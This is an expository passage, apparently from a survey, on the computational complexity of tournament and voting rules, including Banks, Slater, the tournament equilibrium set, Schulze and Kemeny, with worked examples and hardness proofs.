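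The chain cannot contain two contradictory literals. If it contained ¬*p* from level 1 and *p* from level 3, then ¬*p* would beat *u*₂, *u*₂ would beat *p*, and *p* would beat ¬*p*, which is a cycle. The separators are needed because without *u*₂, the chain could place *p* above ¬*p*. Since the literals are consistent, making them all true satisfies every clause.

Conversely, if some assignment satisfies the formula, we can form a chain from *d*, the separators and one true literal from each clause. If *p* and *s* are true, the chain can be *d*, *s*, *u*₂, *p*, *u*₄, *p*, where the two *p*'s are different candidates. No two of the chosen literals contradict each other, so each member of the chain beats all those below it. Each blocker loses to the chain's member on its own level, and every other candidate outside the chain loses to *d*. So *d* is a Banks winner exactly when the formula is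 satisfiable.

### Finding some Banks winner quickly

A year after Woeginger's proof, Hudry (2004), in *A note on "Banks winners in tournaments are difficult to recognize"*, pointed out that finding some Banks winner takes only linear time in the size of the tournament. The method goes through the candidates in any order and builds a chain from the bottom up, adding each candidate who beats everyone already in it. The last candidate added is a Banks winner, because everyone left out lost to somebody in the chain.

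In Example A, with the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, the method starts the chain with *a*, rejects *b*, *c* and *d*, adds *e*, and returns *e*. With the order *d*, *e*, *a*, *b*, *c*, it returns *c* instead. The method can return any Banks winner, because if the order begins with the winner's chain from bottom to top, the method adds the whole chain and then rejects everyone else.

This does not contradict Woeginger's theorem, because a candidate that one run misses may be returned under another order, and there are *m*! orders to try. In the tournament built from a formula, the method returns *d* only if it has already added a candidate from every level when it reaches *d*, and those candidates give a satisfying assignment. If *d* comes first, the method rejects every candidate on the levels and returns a blocker. It has then found a winner easily, but that winner does not show whether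 the formula is satisfiable.

### Slater winners and feedback arc sets

Patrick Slater proposed in 1961 to rank all the candidates so that the ranking reverses as few results as possible. A ranking reverses a result if it places the loser above the winner. Rankings with the fewest reversals are Slater rankings, and the candidates at the top of them are the Slater winners. (If the aim is only to make one candidate beat everybody, without ranking the rest, the candidates who need the fewest reversals are the Copeland winners.)

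In Example A, the ranking *a*, *b*, *c*, *e*, *d* reverses two results, *e*'s win over *a* and *d*'s win over *b*. No ranking reverses fewer, because every ranking must reverse at least one result in each cycle, and two of the cycles have no result in common. In one, *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *e* and *e* beats *a*. In the other, *b* beats *c*, *c* beats *d* and *d* beats *b*. Every other ranking reverses at least three results, so *a* is the only Slater winner. The best rankings with *e* at the top reverse three.

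A feedback arc set of a graph is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles. The results that a ranking reverses form such a set, because all the remaining arrows point down the ranking. Conversely, after removing a feedback arc set, one can rank the candidates so that every remaining arrow points down. This ranking reverses only results in the set. Finding a Slater ranking is therefore the same as finding a smallest feedback arc set in a tournament.

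Richard Karp included the feedback arc set problem for general graphs in his 1972 list of NP-complete problems. The proof did not cover tournaments, because the graphs it constructs leave many pairs of nodes unconnected. Adding arcs between these pairs creates new cycles, which can obscure the ones the proof relies on.

*Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) describes how researchers overcame this obstacle. Jørgen Bang-Jensen and Carsten Thomassen posed the question for tournaments in 1992. In 2005 Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman published a randomized reduction that replaces each node with many copies and fills in the missing results at random. About half of these random results disagree with any given ranking, so they add almost the same number of disagreements to every ranking. Noga Alon removed the randomness in 2006, which proved NP-hardness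 in the ordinary sense. Pierre Charbit, Stéphan Thomassé and Anders Yeo published an independent proof in 2007.

*Computing Slater Rankings Using Similarities Among Candidates* (Conitzer, 2006) gives another proof, which uses groups of similar candidates. Candidates are similar if they have the same results against everyone outside their group. There is always a Slater ranking that keeps each such group together. To see why, suppose a ranking splits a group into two parts with outsiders in between. If the group's members beat most of these outsiders, moving the lower part up past them reduces the number of reversals. If the members lose to most of them, moving the upper part down reduces it. If wins and losses balance, either move leaves the number unchanged. A reduction can therefore replace one candidate with a block of a million similar ones, and a result between two such blocks then counts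 a trillion times.

These theorems also make it hard to recognise Slater winners. Anyone who could recognise them quickly could also build a Slater ranking quickly, by putting a winner at the top, deleting that candidate, and repeating this with the rest.

Slater winners can still be computed for tournaments of moderate size. *Maps of Tournaments* (2026) computed them for 368 tournaments with a solver for integer linear programs, which are linear programs whose variables must be whole numbers. Of these tournaments, 236 had a single Slater winner and 224 had a single Copeland winner. Conitzer also used similar candidates to split large instances into smaller ones, which sometimes made the search drastically faster. Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy proved in 2007 that, for any fixed percentage, such as 1%, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a ranking whose number of reversals exceeds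 the minimum by at most that percentage. The candidate at the top of such a ranking may still not be a Slater winner.

### Lampis's theorem

To decide whether *x* is a Slater winner, it is enough to compare the fewest reversals in any ranking with the fewest in a ranking with *x* at the top. An algorithm can find both numbers by querying an NP oracle, for every *k* from 0 to *m*(*m* − 1)/2, on whether some ranking has at most *k* reversals and whether some ranking with *x* at the top does. In Example A with *x* = *e*, the smallest *k* with a yes answer is 2 for the first question and 3 for the second, so *e* is not a Slater winner. None of the queries depends on an earlier answer, so the problem is in Θ₂ᵖ.

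In *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP*, Lampis (2022) proved that recognising a Slater winner is also Θ₂ᵖ-hard, as Hudry had conjectured. The proof starts from the Θ₂ᵖ-complete problem of deciding whether the largest independent set in a graph has an odd number of nodes. An independent set is a set of nodes with no links between them.

The first step translates this question into one about formulas. In a graph with *g* nodes, each node gets *g* + 1 variables, which must all have the same value and are true if the node is in the set. Clauses prevent two linked nodes from both being chosen. Another *g* variables track whether the number of nodes chosen so far is odd, and the last of these is the special variable. Choosing one more node makes *g* + 1 more variables true, which is more than the *g* tracking variables can offset, so a satisfying assignment with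 the most true variables describes a largest independent set. The question is then whether the special variable is true in such an assignment.

The second step adapts Conitzer's reduction to turn the formula into a tournament. Each variable gets a section of six huge blocks of similar candidates, *A* to *F*. Everyone in the special variable's section beats everyone in the other variables' sections, and the remaining sections follow in a fixed order. Within a section, *D*, *E* and *F* beat *A*, *B* and *C*, and *C* beats *B*, which beats *A*, as does *C*. But *F* beats *E*, *E* beats *D*, and *D* beats *F*. A ranking must break this cycle somewhere. The order *F*, *E*, *D* means that the variable is true, and *D*, *F*, *E* means that it is false. (The third option, *E*, *D*, *F*, is never better than *D*, *F*, *E*.)

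Each clause gets a smaller block, whose results against a variable's section depend on whether the clause contains that variable. The last two columns show how many of the six blocks must be on the wrong side of the clause's block when that block is in its best position.

| The clause contains | Blocks that beat the clause's block | Variable true | Variable false |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither the variable nor its negation | *A*, *B*, *C* | 3 | 3 |
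| the variable | *A*, *B*, *F* | 2 | 3 |
| its negation | *A*, *C*, *D* | 3 | 2 |

For example, if the clause contains the variable and the variable is true, the best position is just below *F*, which leaves only *A* and *B* on the wrong side. Placing the clause's block above or below the whole section always puts three blocks on the wrong side. The clause's block can be inside only one section, so its position can reduce the number of blocks on the wrong side by at most one, and it does so exactly when the assignment satisfies the clause.

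The block sizes determine which requirements take priority in a Slater ranking. Reversing the result between two huge blocks reverses so many individual results that a Slater ranking must keep the sections in order and break each cycle only once. The next priority is to satisfy every clause, which is always possible because making all the variables false satisfies the formula. Finally, Lampis makes each *E* block two candidates larger than the other huge blocks. The order *F*, *E*, *D*, which makes a variable true, reverses only the result between *D* and *F*, while making a variable false reverses a result that involves *E*. A Slater ranking therefore makes as many variables true as it can.

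The special variable's *E* block has one extra candidate, which breaks ties in favour of making that variable true. The variable's section is at the top of the ranking, and its *F* block is at the top of that section exactly when the variable is true. So the top member of this *F* block is a Slater winner exactly when the largest independent set has odd size.

The number of candidates is polynomial in the size of the formula but enormous. With the block sizes that Lampis suggests, a formula with ten variables and clauses in total would need about 10²⁵ candidates in each huge block. The problem may be easier for much smaller tournaments, but it remains hard with only seven voters, because seven are enough to produce Lampis's tournaments.

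### Why a Slater win has no short proof

A ranking with *x* at the top and *k* reversals proves that *k* reversals are enough to put *x* there, but not that every other such ranking needs at least *k*. In Example A, two cycles with no result in common were enough to prove this lower bound, but in other tournaments even the largest collection of such cycles may give too low a number. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, proved that checking whether a given ranking is a Slater ranking is coNP-complete. A ranking with fewer reversals is a short proof that the given one is not a Slater ranking, but there is probably no comparably short proof that a ranking is one.

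On standard assumptions, Lampis's theorem rules out any other kind of short proof. If every Slater win had a proof that an algorithm could check in polynomial time, recognising Slater winners would be in NP. Every problem in Θ₂ᵖ reduces to recognising Slater winners, so all of Θ₂ᵖ would be in NP. Θ₂ᵖ contains coNP, as Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2019) note in *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner*, so NP and coNP would be equal. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof that no assignment satisfies it. Most complexity theorists expect that NP and coNP are different.

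The complete table of results has only *m*(*m* − 1)/2 entries and determines the Slater winners, but checking is difficult because nobody knows how to work out the winners from the table in polynomial time.

By the same argument, if every candidate who is not a Slater winner had a short, easily checked proof of this, Θ₂ᵖ would lie inside coNP, and NP and coNP would again be equal. A chain is a short proof that a candidate is a Banks winner, but if every candidate who is not a Banks winner had a short proof of that too, an NP-complete problem would be in coNP, and the two classes would also be equal.

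## Recognising members of the tournament equilibrium set

In 1990 the political scientist Thomas Schwartz proposed the tournament equilibrium set, a rule that disregards a candidate's loss to an opponent who is weak among those who beat that candidate. It always selects one or more of the Banks winners. On standard assumptions, recognising its winners is harder than recognising Banks or Slater winners.

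### A rule defined in terms of itself

A candidate's dominators are the candidates that beat it. Its serious challengers are the members of the tournament equilibrium set of the smaller tournament among its dominators, so the definition is recursive. A nonempty set of candidates is retentive if it contains the serious challengers of all its members. A retentive set is minimal if it contains no smaller retentive set. The tournament equilibrium set consists of all members of minimal retentive sets.

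The definition is not circular, because no candidate dominates itself, so each step applies the rule to fewer candidates. In a three-candidate cycle, each candidate has one dominator, so a retentive set that contains one candidate must contain all three.

Dickey and Terzoglou give an example with four candidates. Candidates *a*, *b* and *c* form a cycle in which *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*. The fourth candidate, *d*, loses to *a* and *c* but beats *b*.

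| Candidate | Dominators | Serious challengers |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *c* | *c* |
| *b* | *a*, *d* | *a* |
| *c* | *b* | *b* |
| *d* | *a*, *c* | *c* |

Candidate *b* loses to both *a* and *d*, but *a* beats *d*, so a retentive set that contains *b* must contain *a*. A retentive set that contains *a* must contain *c*, and therefore also *b*. These three candidates form a retentive set. A retentive set that contains *d* must contain *c*, and therefore also *a* and *b*, so it is not minimal. The winners are *a*, *b* and *c*.

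The contestation graph has an arrow from *x* to *y* whenever *x* is a serious challenger of *y*. In the example, the arrows run from *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, *c* to *a* and *c* to *d*. A set is retentive exactly when no arrow enters it from outside. The minimal retentive sets are therefore the strongly connected components that no arrow enters from another component, called source components. Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton described the rule this way in 1993.

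Computing the graph once is not enough, because a smaller tournament can have arrows that the larger one lacks. Without *c*, *a* is the only one that beats *d*, so *a* becomes a serious challenger of *d* although no result has changed.

In Example A, the only serious challenger of *a* is *e*, the only one of *b* and of *c* is *a*, and the only one of *e* is *b*. The three dominators of *d* form a cycle, so all of them are serious challengers of *d*. The only source component consists of *a*, *b* and *e*. Candidate *c* is a Banks winner but challenges only *d*, who challenges nobody. Brandt and colleagues present the same tournament, with different candidate names, as the one Schwartz used to show that the two rules differ.

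Schwartz also proved that every member of the tournament equilibrium set is a Banks winner. This is clear for a Condorcet winner. Any other member *x* is a serious challenger of some candidate *y*, since otherwise no arrow would leave *x* and it could not belong to a source component with others. By induction on the size of the tournament, *x* is at the top of a chain of *y*'s dominators that no other dominator of *y* can extend. No candidate can extend the chain formed by adding *y* at the bottom either, because that candidate would have to beat *y* and would then be a dominator of *y* that could extend the original chain.

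We can also reach the rule from any other tournament solution. We use that solution to choose the serious challengers, then select the members of the resulting minimal retentive sets. This gives a new rule, and we can repeat the step on it. Dickey and Terzoglou cite a proof that at most *m*/2 steps produce the tournament equilibrium set, whatever the starting rule. For example, if we start with the rule that selects everybody, the first step gives the top cycle. In Example A, the second step already gives *a*, *b* and *e*.

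### From NP-hard to PSPACE-complete

In 2008, Brandt, Fischer and colleagues proved in *A Computational Analysis of the Tournament Equilibrium Set* that recognising a member is NP-hard. They adapted their Banks set reduction, in which *d* wins exactly when a formula is satisfiable. Between each clause's level and the next, they put a separator, then an extra level of three candidates, then another separator. Each candidate on the extra level loses to one of the three literals on the clause level before it and beats the other two. The three-clause formula from the previous section now produces 29 candidates instead of 17.

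If the formula is not satisfiable, *d* is not a Banks winner and so is not in the tournament equilibrium set. If it is satisfiable, a chain of true literals runs through the levels. In the contestation graph, *d* challenges the chosen literal on the last level, the literal challenges that level's blocker, and the blocker challenges *d*. The blocker also reaches every other alternative, so *d* does too and is a winner. Proving that *d* challenges the literal requires proving that *d* wins among the literal's dominators, which is a similar problem with one level fewer. The extra levels ensure that when the argument reaches an earlier clause, only its chosen literal remains.

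Brandt and colleagues saw no obvious reason for the problem to be in NP and suspected that it might be harder. They also developed a method to compute the rule faster in practice, though it still takes exponential time in the worst case. It starts from the Copeland winners, who have the fewest dominators, and adds serious challengers until none are missing. It then returns the top cycle of the contestation graph on the collected candidates. On random tournaments with 100 candidates in which each result was a coin toss, the average time fell from 53 seconds to about 10. When the higher-ranked candidate won with probability 80%, it fell from over five hours to about 8 seconds.

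Recognising a member is in PSPACE because an algorithm can follow the definition using polynomial memory. It finds each candidate's serious challengers by calling itself on that candidate's dominators. These calls nest at most *m* deep, and each level stores one contestation graph, so O(*m*³) bits are enough if the algorithm recomputes answers instead of storing them.

For 18 years the problem was known only to be NP-hard and in PSPACE. In November 2026 Dickey and Terzoglou proved that it is PSPACE-complete. They used OpenAI's ChatGPT mainly to develop the reduction and Anthropic's Claude mainly to check the proofs. The strategy came from *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (Dickey, Psomas and Terzoglou, 2026), which is about a recursive rule that uses the sizes of the majorities.

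### Turning quantifiers into candidates

The reduction starts from quantified Boolean formulas, in which each variable comes with "for every" or "there is". One example states that for every *x*₁ there are an *x*₂ and an *x*₃ that satisfy two clauses, "*x*₁ or *x*₂ or *x*₃" and "¬*x*₁ or ¬*x*₂ or *x*₃". This formula is true because making *x*₃ true satisfies both clauses. Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete. Trying both values of every variable in turn takes little memory but may take exponential time.

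The tournament has a separate candidate for each literal in each clause. A variable is true if its candidates are present and false if they are absent, and the same applies to negated literals. The recursion removes candidates because the tournament among *y*'s dominators leaves out everyone who loses to *y*.

A clause is false exactly when the candidates for its negated literals are all present and those for its other literals are all absent. Each clause has three more candidates, an output and two helpers, whose results make the output lose when the clause is false and win otherwise. If the clause has no negated literals, the output beats the literals, the literals beat the helpers, and the helpers beat the output. When any literal is present, the three groups form a cycle and the output is a winner. When none is present, one helper beats everyone left. If the clause has one negated literal,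 that literal beats the output and both helpers, so it is a Condorcet winner when the other two literals are absent.

The rest of the construction relies on paths in the contestation graph. If some candidate, the root, can reach every other candidate, then every source component must contain the root. There is therefore only one source component, and a candidate is a winner exactly when it has a path to the root.

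Two extra candidates connect each further clause to the earlier ones. The output of the first clause is also the output of the whole formula. Its only path back goes through the new clause's output, and is open only if the new clause is true, so the first clause's output is a winner exactly when all the clauses are true.

### Two readers and one shared copy

A quantifier has to combine the answers for two values of its variable. For each quantifier, starting with the innermost, Dickey and Terzoglou add six candidates, two of them called readers, around a single copy of the tournament. Building a separate copy for each value would double the tournament's size at every quantifier.

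The reader *R*₁ loses to every candidate in the copy, so its dominators include the whole copy, in which the variable is true. The reader *R*₀ beats the variable's own candidates and loses to the rest of the copy, so its dominators include the copy with the variable false. Finding the serious challengers of the two readers therefore evaluates the formula for both values of the variable.

The quantifier determines how the return paths combine these answers:

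- For "there is", the output has two possible paths to the root, one through each reader. The path through *R*₁ is open if the rest of the formula is true when the variable is true, and the path through *R*₀ is open if it is true when the variable is false. One open path is enough, so the paths work in parallel.
- For "for every", a new candidate becomes the output and *R*₁ is the root. The only way back runs from the new output to *R*₀, then through a linking candidate to the old output, and finally to *R*₁. The step into *R*₀ is open only if the formula holds with the variable false, and the step into *R*₁ only if it holds with the variable true. The steps are in series, so both must be open.

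In the example, one sequence of readers makes *x*₁ and *x*₂ true and *x*₃ false. This leaves both negated literals of the second clause and removes *x*₃, so the clause's output loses. Another makes all three true, so both clauses hold. The two "there is" layers require only one such success for each value of *x*₁, but the outermost layer requires a success for both values.

Because every two candidates in a tournament must have a result, the dominators that the readers need outside the copy could affect which dominators win. A pair of candidates called a shield prevents this. Let *A* be the nonempty group whose winners we want to know and *B* the group we want to ignore. The results between *A* and *B* can be anything. Add *u*, who beats everyone in *A* and *B*, and *v*, who beats *u* and everyone in *B* but loses to everyone in *A*. The winners are then *u*, *v* and the winners of *A* on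 its own.

The only serious challenger of each candidate in *A* is *u*, because *u* beats all of that candidate's other dominators. The only dominator of *u* is *v*, and the dominators of *v* are exactly the members of *A*. The contestation graph therefore has a cycle from the winners of *A* to *v*, then to *u*, and back to the winners of *A*. Members of *B* have no arrows into this cycle, and *v* challenges each of them, so none of them wins.

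In a "there is" layer, shields also prevent the candidates in the copy from seriously challenging one another. This removes any unintended path from the output to the root.

For a formula with *k* clauses and *v* variables, the tournament has 8*k* + 6*v* − 2 candidates, which comes to 32 in the example. With 100 clauses and 50 variables, it has 1,098 candidates, although the recursion may have to run through about 10¹⁵ combinations of values.

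### No short proof of winning or losing

The argument against short proofs for Slater winners also applies here, with a stronger conclusion. If every member of the tournament equilibrium set had a short, easily checked proof of membership, NP would equal PSPACE. This would imply that NP equals coNP, but nobody has proved that NP = coNP implies NP = PSPACE.

The obvious kind of proof quickly becomes long. To show that *x* is a serious challenger of *y*, one must show that *x* wins among *y*'s dominators, which requires proving further challenges in smaller tournaments. Each "for every" layer in the reduction depends on two such results, so the number of results to prove can double with each layer.

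Proving that a candidate is not a member is no easier. Swapping the yes and no answers of a PSPACE-complete problem gives another PSPACE-complete problem, because an algorithm with limited memory can reverse its answer. Short proofs of non-membership would therefore also make NP equal to PSPACE.

### Schwartz's conjecture

Schwartz conjectured that every tournament has only one minimal retentive set. This is equivalent to the tournament equilibrium set being monotonic, which means that a winner who turns a loss into a win remains a winner. The conjecture would also have implied that the tournament equilibrium set is contained in the minimal covering set.

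For two decades, the evidence supported Schwartz's conjecture. Computer searches checked every tournament with up to 12 candidates and billions of random ones with up to 50, and found no counterexample. Then *A counterexample to a conjecture of Schwartz* (Brandt, Chudnovsky and colleagues, 2011) proved that one exists with about 10¹³⁶ candidates.

Their proof divides a tournament into two parts, *A* and *B*, such that for every chain in one part, somebody in the other part beats all its members. Part *A* has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 candidates, and none of its chains has more than 30 members. Paul Erdős and Leo Moser had used randomly chosen results to prove that such tournaments exist, without constructing one. For each chain in *A*, part *B* has a candidate who beats exactly the members of that chain and loses to everyone else in *A*. The same random argument shows that *B* can be arranged so that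 its chains have at most 900 members. Together, the members of such a chain beat at most 900 × 30 = 27,000 candidates in *A*, so somebody in *A* beats them all.

The counterexample consists of two copies of this tournament. Each candidate in the second copy beats everyone in the corresponding part of the first copy and loses to everyone in the other part. Let *y* be a candidate in part *A* of the first copy, and suppose a chain of *y*'s dominators has a candidate from the second copy at the top. Every member of the chain is then in part *A* of one of the copies. Some candidate in part *B* of the first copy beats *y* and every member of the chain, so the chain can be extended. Hence no Banks winner among *y*'s dominators comes from the second copy. Serious challengers are Banks winners among the dominators, so all of *y*'s serious challengers are in the first copy. The same argument works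 for every other candidate, so the two copies are disjoint retentive sets.

*A tournament of order 24 with two disjoint TEQ-retentive sets* (Brandt and Seedig, 2013) gives an explicit counterexample with a similar structure. It has two identical groups of 12 candidates, each divided into halves of six. Candidate *x*₁, for example, loses to six members of each group, but its serious challengers are three members of its own group. Both groups are minimal retentive sets, so the rule selects all 24 candidates.

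*A Further Step Towards an Understanding of the Tournament Equilibrium Set* (2016) proves that the conjecture holds for up to 14 candidates. The smallest counterexample therefore has between 15 and 24 candidates, and the rule is monotonic in all smaller tournaments. Large counterexamples seem to be extremely rare.

### Hardness when there is only one minimal retentive set

Dickey and Terzoglou showed that it is hard to tell which candidates belong to the tournament equilibrium set even without competing retentive sets. In the tournaments their reduction produces, every subtournament, meaning the tournament among some subset of the candidates, has a unique minimal retentive set.

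The uniqueness follows from a more general theorem that a tournament has only one minimal retentive set if some candidate *v* has at most four dominators. Two different minimal retentive sets cannot overlap, and each must contain at least two dominators of *v* unless it contains *v*. If *v* is in neither set, each contains exactly two of its dominators. Dickey and Terzoglou show that no candidate in the whole tournament beats both members of either pair, and that two such pairs cannot exist together. A similar argument rules out the case where *v* is in one of the sets. It is not known whether five dominators would also guarantee uniqueness.

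In the reduction, every subtournament has a candidate with at most three dominators within it. The other candidates can have any number. For example, in a tournament without cycles, the top candidate of every subtournament has no dominators within it, but the bottom candidate of the whole tournament loses to everyone. The difficulty of recognising a member depends on the bound on dominators.

| Every subtournament has a candidate with at most | Recognising a given member |
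|---|---|
| one dominator | O(*m*²) |
| two dominators | NP-hard |
| three dominators | PSPACE-complete |
| four dominators | PSPACE-complete |

If a candidate *a* loses only to *b*, the recursion does not branch. If *b* has no dominators, *b* is the only winner. Otherwise the winners are *a*, *b* and the winners among *b*'s dominators, so only one smaller problem remains. In the four-candidate example, *a* loses only to *c*, and *c* loses only to *b*, so the winners are *a*, *c* and *b*.

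The NP-hardness proof for a bound of two dominators reduces from ordinary satisfiability, which needs only "there is" layers. The "for every" layer needs a bound of three. It is not known whether recognising a member is PSPACE-complete with a bound of two.

### Finding winners without recognising them all

If some candidate in a tournament has at most four dominators, an algorithm can find one member of the tournament equilibrium set in O(*m*²) steps. If one of those dominators beats all the others, it is a winner. In Example A, *b* loses to *a* and *d*, and *a* beats *d*, so *a* is a winner. Otherwise, the algorithm checks which pairs of dominators have no candidate in the tournament that beats both, which is enough to identify a winner. As with the Banks set, finding some winner can thus be much easier than recognising a particular one.

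Knowing one winner also helps to find the others. If every subtournament has a candidate with at most four dominators, an algorithm can start with one winner and repeatedly add the serious challengers of those already found. It finds these challengers by applying the same procedure to smaller tournaments. The algorithm must start from a winner. If it started from *d* in the four-candidate example, it would add *c*, *b* and *a* but never remove *d*, which is not a winner.

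Every candidate whose dominators the algorithm examines, at any depth, is a winner of the original tournament. Each smaller tournament therefore consists of the candidates who beat everyone in some subset of the *t* winners. There are at most 2^*t* such subsets (1,024 for ten winners), so if the algorithm stores its answers, it finds all the winners in O(2^*t* · *m*²) steps. If there are many winners, the algorithm can stop after finding *k* of them, which takes O(2^(*k*−1) · *m*²) steps.

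Every tournament with at most ten candidates has a candidate with at most four dominators, because the average number of dominators is (*m* − 1)/2. Larger tournaments may have no such candidate, and it remains open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find a winner in every tournament. The PSPACE-completeness proof does not settle how hard it is to recognise a member when the number of voters is fixed, although the problem is NP-hard with seven voters.

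## Deciding winners when comparisons carry weights

The Banks set, the Slater rule and the tournament equilibrium set are hard to compute even though they depend only on who beat whom. Rules that use the vote counts have more data to process, so they might be even harder. We can check by comparing them with counterparts that ignore the counts: Borda with Copeland, the weighted uncovered set with the ordinary one, and John Kemeny's 1959 rule with the Slater rule.

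### Borda, maximin and the weighted uncovered set

An algorithm can find the Borda winners by computing the total of each row in the table of vote counts, and the maximin winners by computing the smallest entry of each row. Both methods take O(*m*²) steps, and both return *a* in Example B.

When the input consists of rankings, the Borda rule is easier to compute than the Copeland rule by the obvious methods. A candidate's Borda total is the number of candidates below it in each ranking, added up over all voters. In Example B, *a* has 2, 1, 2, 3 and 3 candidates below it, so its Borda total is 11. The obvious method for Borda reads each ranking once without comparing pairs, so it takes O(*nm*) steps, compared with O(*nm*²) for working out the majority results that the Copeland rule needs.

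An algorithm can test whether candidate *y* is in the weighted uncovered set by comparing *y*'s row, entry by entry, with the row of each candidate that beats *y*. This takes O(*m*²) steps for one candidate and O(*m*³) for all of them. In Example B, *a* covers the other three candidates and no candidate beats *a*, so the algorithm returns *a* alone.

The vote counts do not change the parallel complexity of these problems either. TC⁰ circuits can add many numbers at once, so they can recognise a Borda winner, and the problem is TC⁰-complete, as it is for the Copeland rule. AC⁰ circuits can compare two numbers, so deciding membership in the weighted uncovered set is in AC⁰, as it is for the unweighted set.

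The counts seem to slow down the fastest way of computing the whole set. One matrix product is enough for the ordinary uncovered set, but for the weighted version we need to know, for every *x* and *y*, against how many candidates *x* gets at least as many votes as *y*. This is a dominance product, which takes two matrices and counts, for each row of one and each column of the other, the positions where the row's entry is at most the column's. *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method* (Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, 2021) describes a method by Jiří Matoušek that takes about *m*^((3+ω)/2) steps. With ω = 9/4, this is *m*^2.625, compared with *m*^2.25 for the ordinary uncovered set.

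### The Schulze method

The Debian Project and the Wikimedia Foundation have both used a rule by Markus Schulze that compares candidates through chains of contests. Example C, which adapts an example from Holliday, Mossé and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles*, has four candidates and the following margins of victory:

| Winner | Loser | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | *a* | 12 |
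| *a* | *c* | 10 |
| *b* | *c* | 8 |
| *c* | *d* | 6 |
| *d* | *b* | 4 |
| *a* | *b* | 2 |

McGarvey's method constructs a set of voters whose rankings produce these margins. To give *d* its margin over *a*, six voters rank *d*, *a*, *b*, *c* and six rank *c*, *b*, *d*, *a*. All 12 prefer *d* to *a*, and every other pair ties. Repeating this for each margin takes 42 voters.

The strength of a chain is the smallest margin in it. A chain may also step from a candidate to one that beat it, which counts as a negative margin. The Schulze method finds the strongest chain from each candidate to every other, which computer scientists call a widest path. A candidate wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back. In Example C, the strengths are as follows.

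| | to *a* | to *b* | to *c* | to *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from *a* | – | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| from *b* | 6 | – | 8 | 6 |
| from *c* | 6 | 4 | – | 6 |
| from *d* | 12 | 4 | 10 | – |

Candidate *b* lost to both *a* and *d*, but it is the only winner because its chain through *c* and *d* to *a* has strength 6, while every chain to *b* has strength at most 4.

An algorithm can test one candidate by adapting Dijkstra's shortest-path method. It starts from the candidate and repeatedly selects the remaining rival reachable by the strongest chain. A similar search in the opposite direction finds the strongest chains back to the candidate. Together, the two searches take O(*m*²) steps.

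Schulze's own algorithm finds all the winners by computing the strongest chains between all pairs in O(*m*³) steps, and a method based on matrix multiplication does this in about *m*^2.625 steps with the current bound on ω. Sornat and colleagues found a randomized algorithm that avoids computing all these chains and takes O(*m*² log⁴ *m*) steps on average. It deletes contests in order of increasing margin and tracks the strongly connected components. Whenever a component splits, the algorithm keeps only the parts that no remaining arrow enters from outside.

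In Example C, all four candidates are still in one component after the algorithm deletes the negative margins and *a*'s win over *b*. Once it also deletes *d*'s win over *b*, no edge enters *b*. The other three candidates still form a cycle, but *b*'s win over *c* is an edge into that cycle, so the algorithm discards all three and returns *b*.

If the input consists of rankings, computing the margins is the slowest step. Sornat and colleagues proved that this is about as hard as computing a dominance product when there are about as many voters as candidates. To compute the dominance product of two *r*-by-*r* matrices, we create one candidate for each row of the left matrix, one for each column of the right matrix, and *r* voters. The *k*th voter ranks the candidates by the *k*th entry of their row or column, from smallest to largest. The number of voters who prefer a row's candidate to a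 column's candidate is the corresponding entry of the dominance product.

Researchers believe that computing a dominance product takes at least about *r*^2.5 steps. By a similar reduction, recognising a Schulze winner or finding any Schulze winner from about *m* rankings in substantially fewer than *m*^2.5 steps would also be a breakthrough. Such results belong to fine-grained complexity, which studies how large the exponent must be for problems already known to be in P. They do not apply to every rule defined by the vote counts, since the Borda rule needs only O(*nm*) steps.

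When all margins are equal, the Schulze winners are exactly the members of the top cycle, because only the existence of a chain of wins matters. Deciding membership in the top cycle is in AC⁰, but Theresa Csar, Martin Lackner and Reinhard Pichler proved in 2018 that recognising a Schulze winner is NL-complete. NL lies inside P and contains the problems no harder than deciding whether one node of a directed graph can reach another. It is strictly larger than AC⁰, so margins make the problem harder. The circuit for the top cycle requires a result between every pair, but many pairs may have none when only wins of at least a certain margin count.

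### Kemeny's rule

Kemeny's rule chooses the rankings that have the fewest disagreements with the voters, counting one disagreement each time a voter and the ranking order a pair of candidates differently. The Kemeny winners are the candidates at the top of these rankings. In Example B, the ranking *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* has 11 disagreements. No ranking has fewer, because even agreeing with the majority on every pair would leave 10, and the cycle among *b*, *c* and *d* forces at least one more. Two other rankings also have 11 disagreements, and both place *a* at the top.

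Ranking the loser of a contest above its winner adds as many disagreements as the winner's margin. Kemeny's rule therefore minimises the total margin of the reversed results, whereas the Slater rule minimises their number. In a three-candidate cycle with margins 5, 3 and 1, all three candidates are Slater winners. Kemeny's rule reverses only the result with margin 1, so the candidate who lost that contest is the only Kemeny winner.

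Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel (2006), in *The complexity of Kemeny elections*, proved that recognising a Kemeny winner is Θ₂ᵖ-complete, the same class as recognising a Slater winner. An algorithm can again ask an NP oracle about every possible number of disagreements at once. The number of disagreements is at most *nm*(*m* − 1)/2, which is polynomial in the input size because the input contains all *n* rankings.

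An equivalent definition of Θ₂ᵖ allows only about log *m* questions on an input of size *m*, but lets each question depend on the earlier answers. For Kemeny's rule, we can find the minimum by repeatedly halving the range of its possible values. In Example B, the minimum lies between 0 and 30, so five questions find it, and a sixth determines whether a ranking with *a* at the top achieves it.

Hardness is easier to prove with vote counts than for the Slater rule, because a reduction can start directly from the feedback arc set problem for general graphs. A margin of 2 can represent an arrow, and a tie can represent a missing one. McGarvey's method produces these margins with two voters for each arrow, and the best rankings then reverse the arrows in a smallest feedback arc set. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick used the feedback arc set problem to prove NP-hardness in 1989, more than fifteen years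 before anyone proved it for tournaments.

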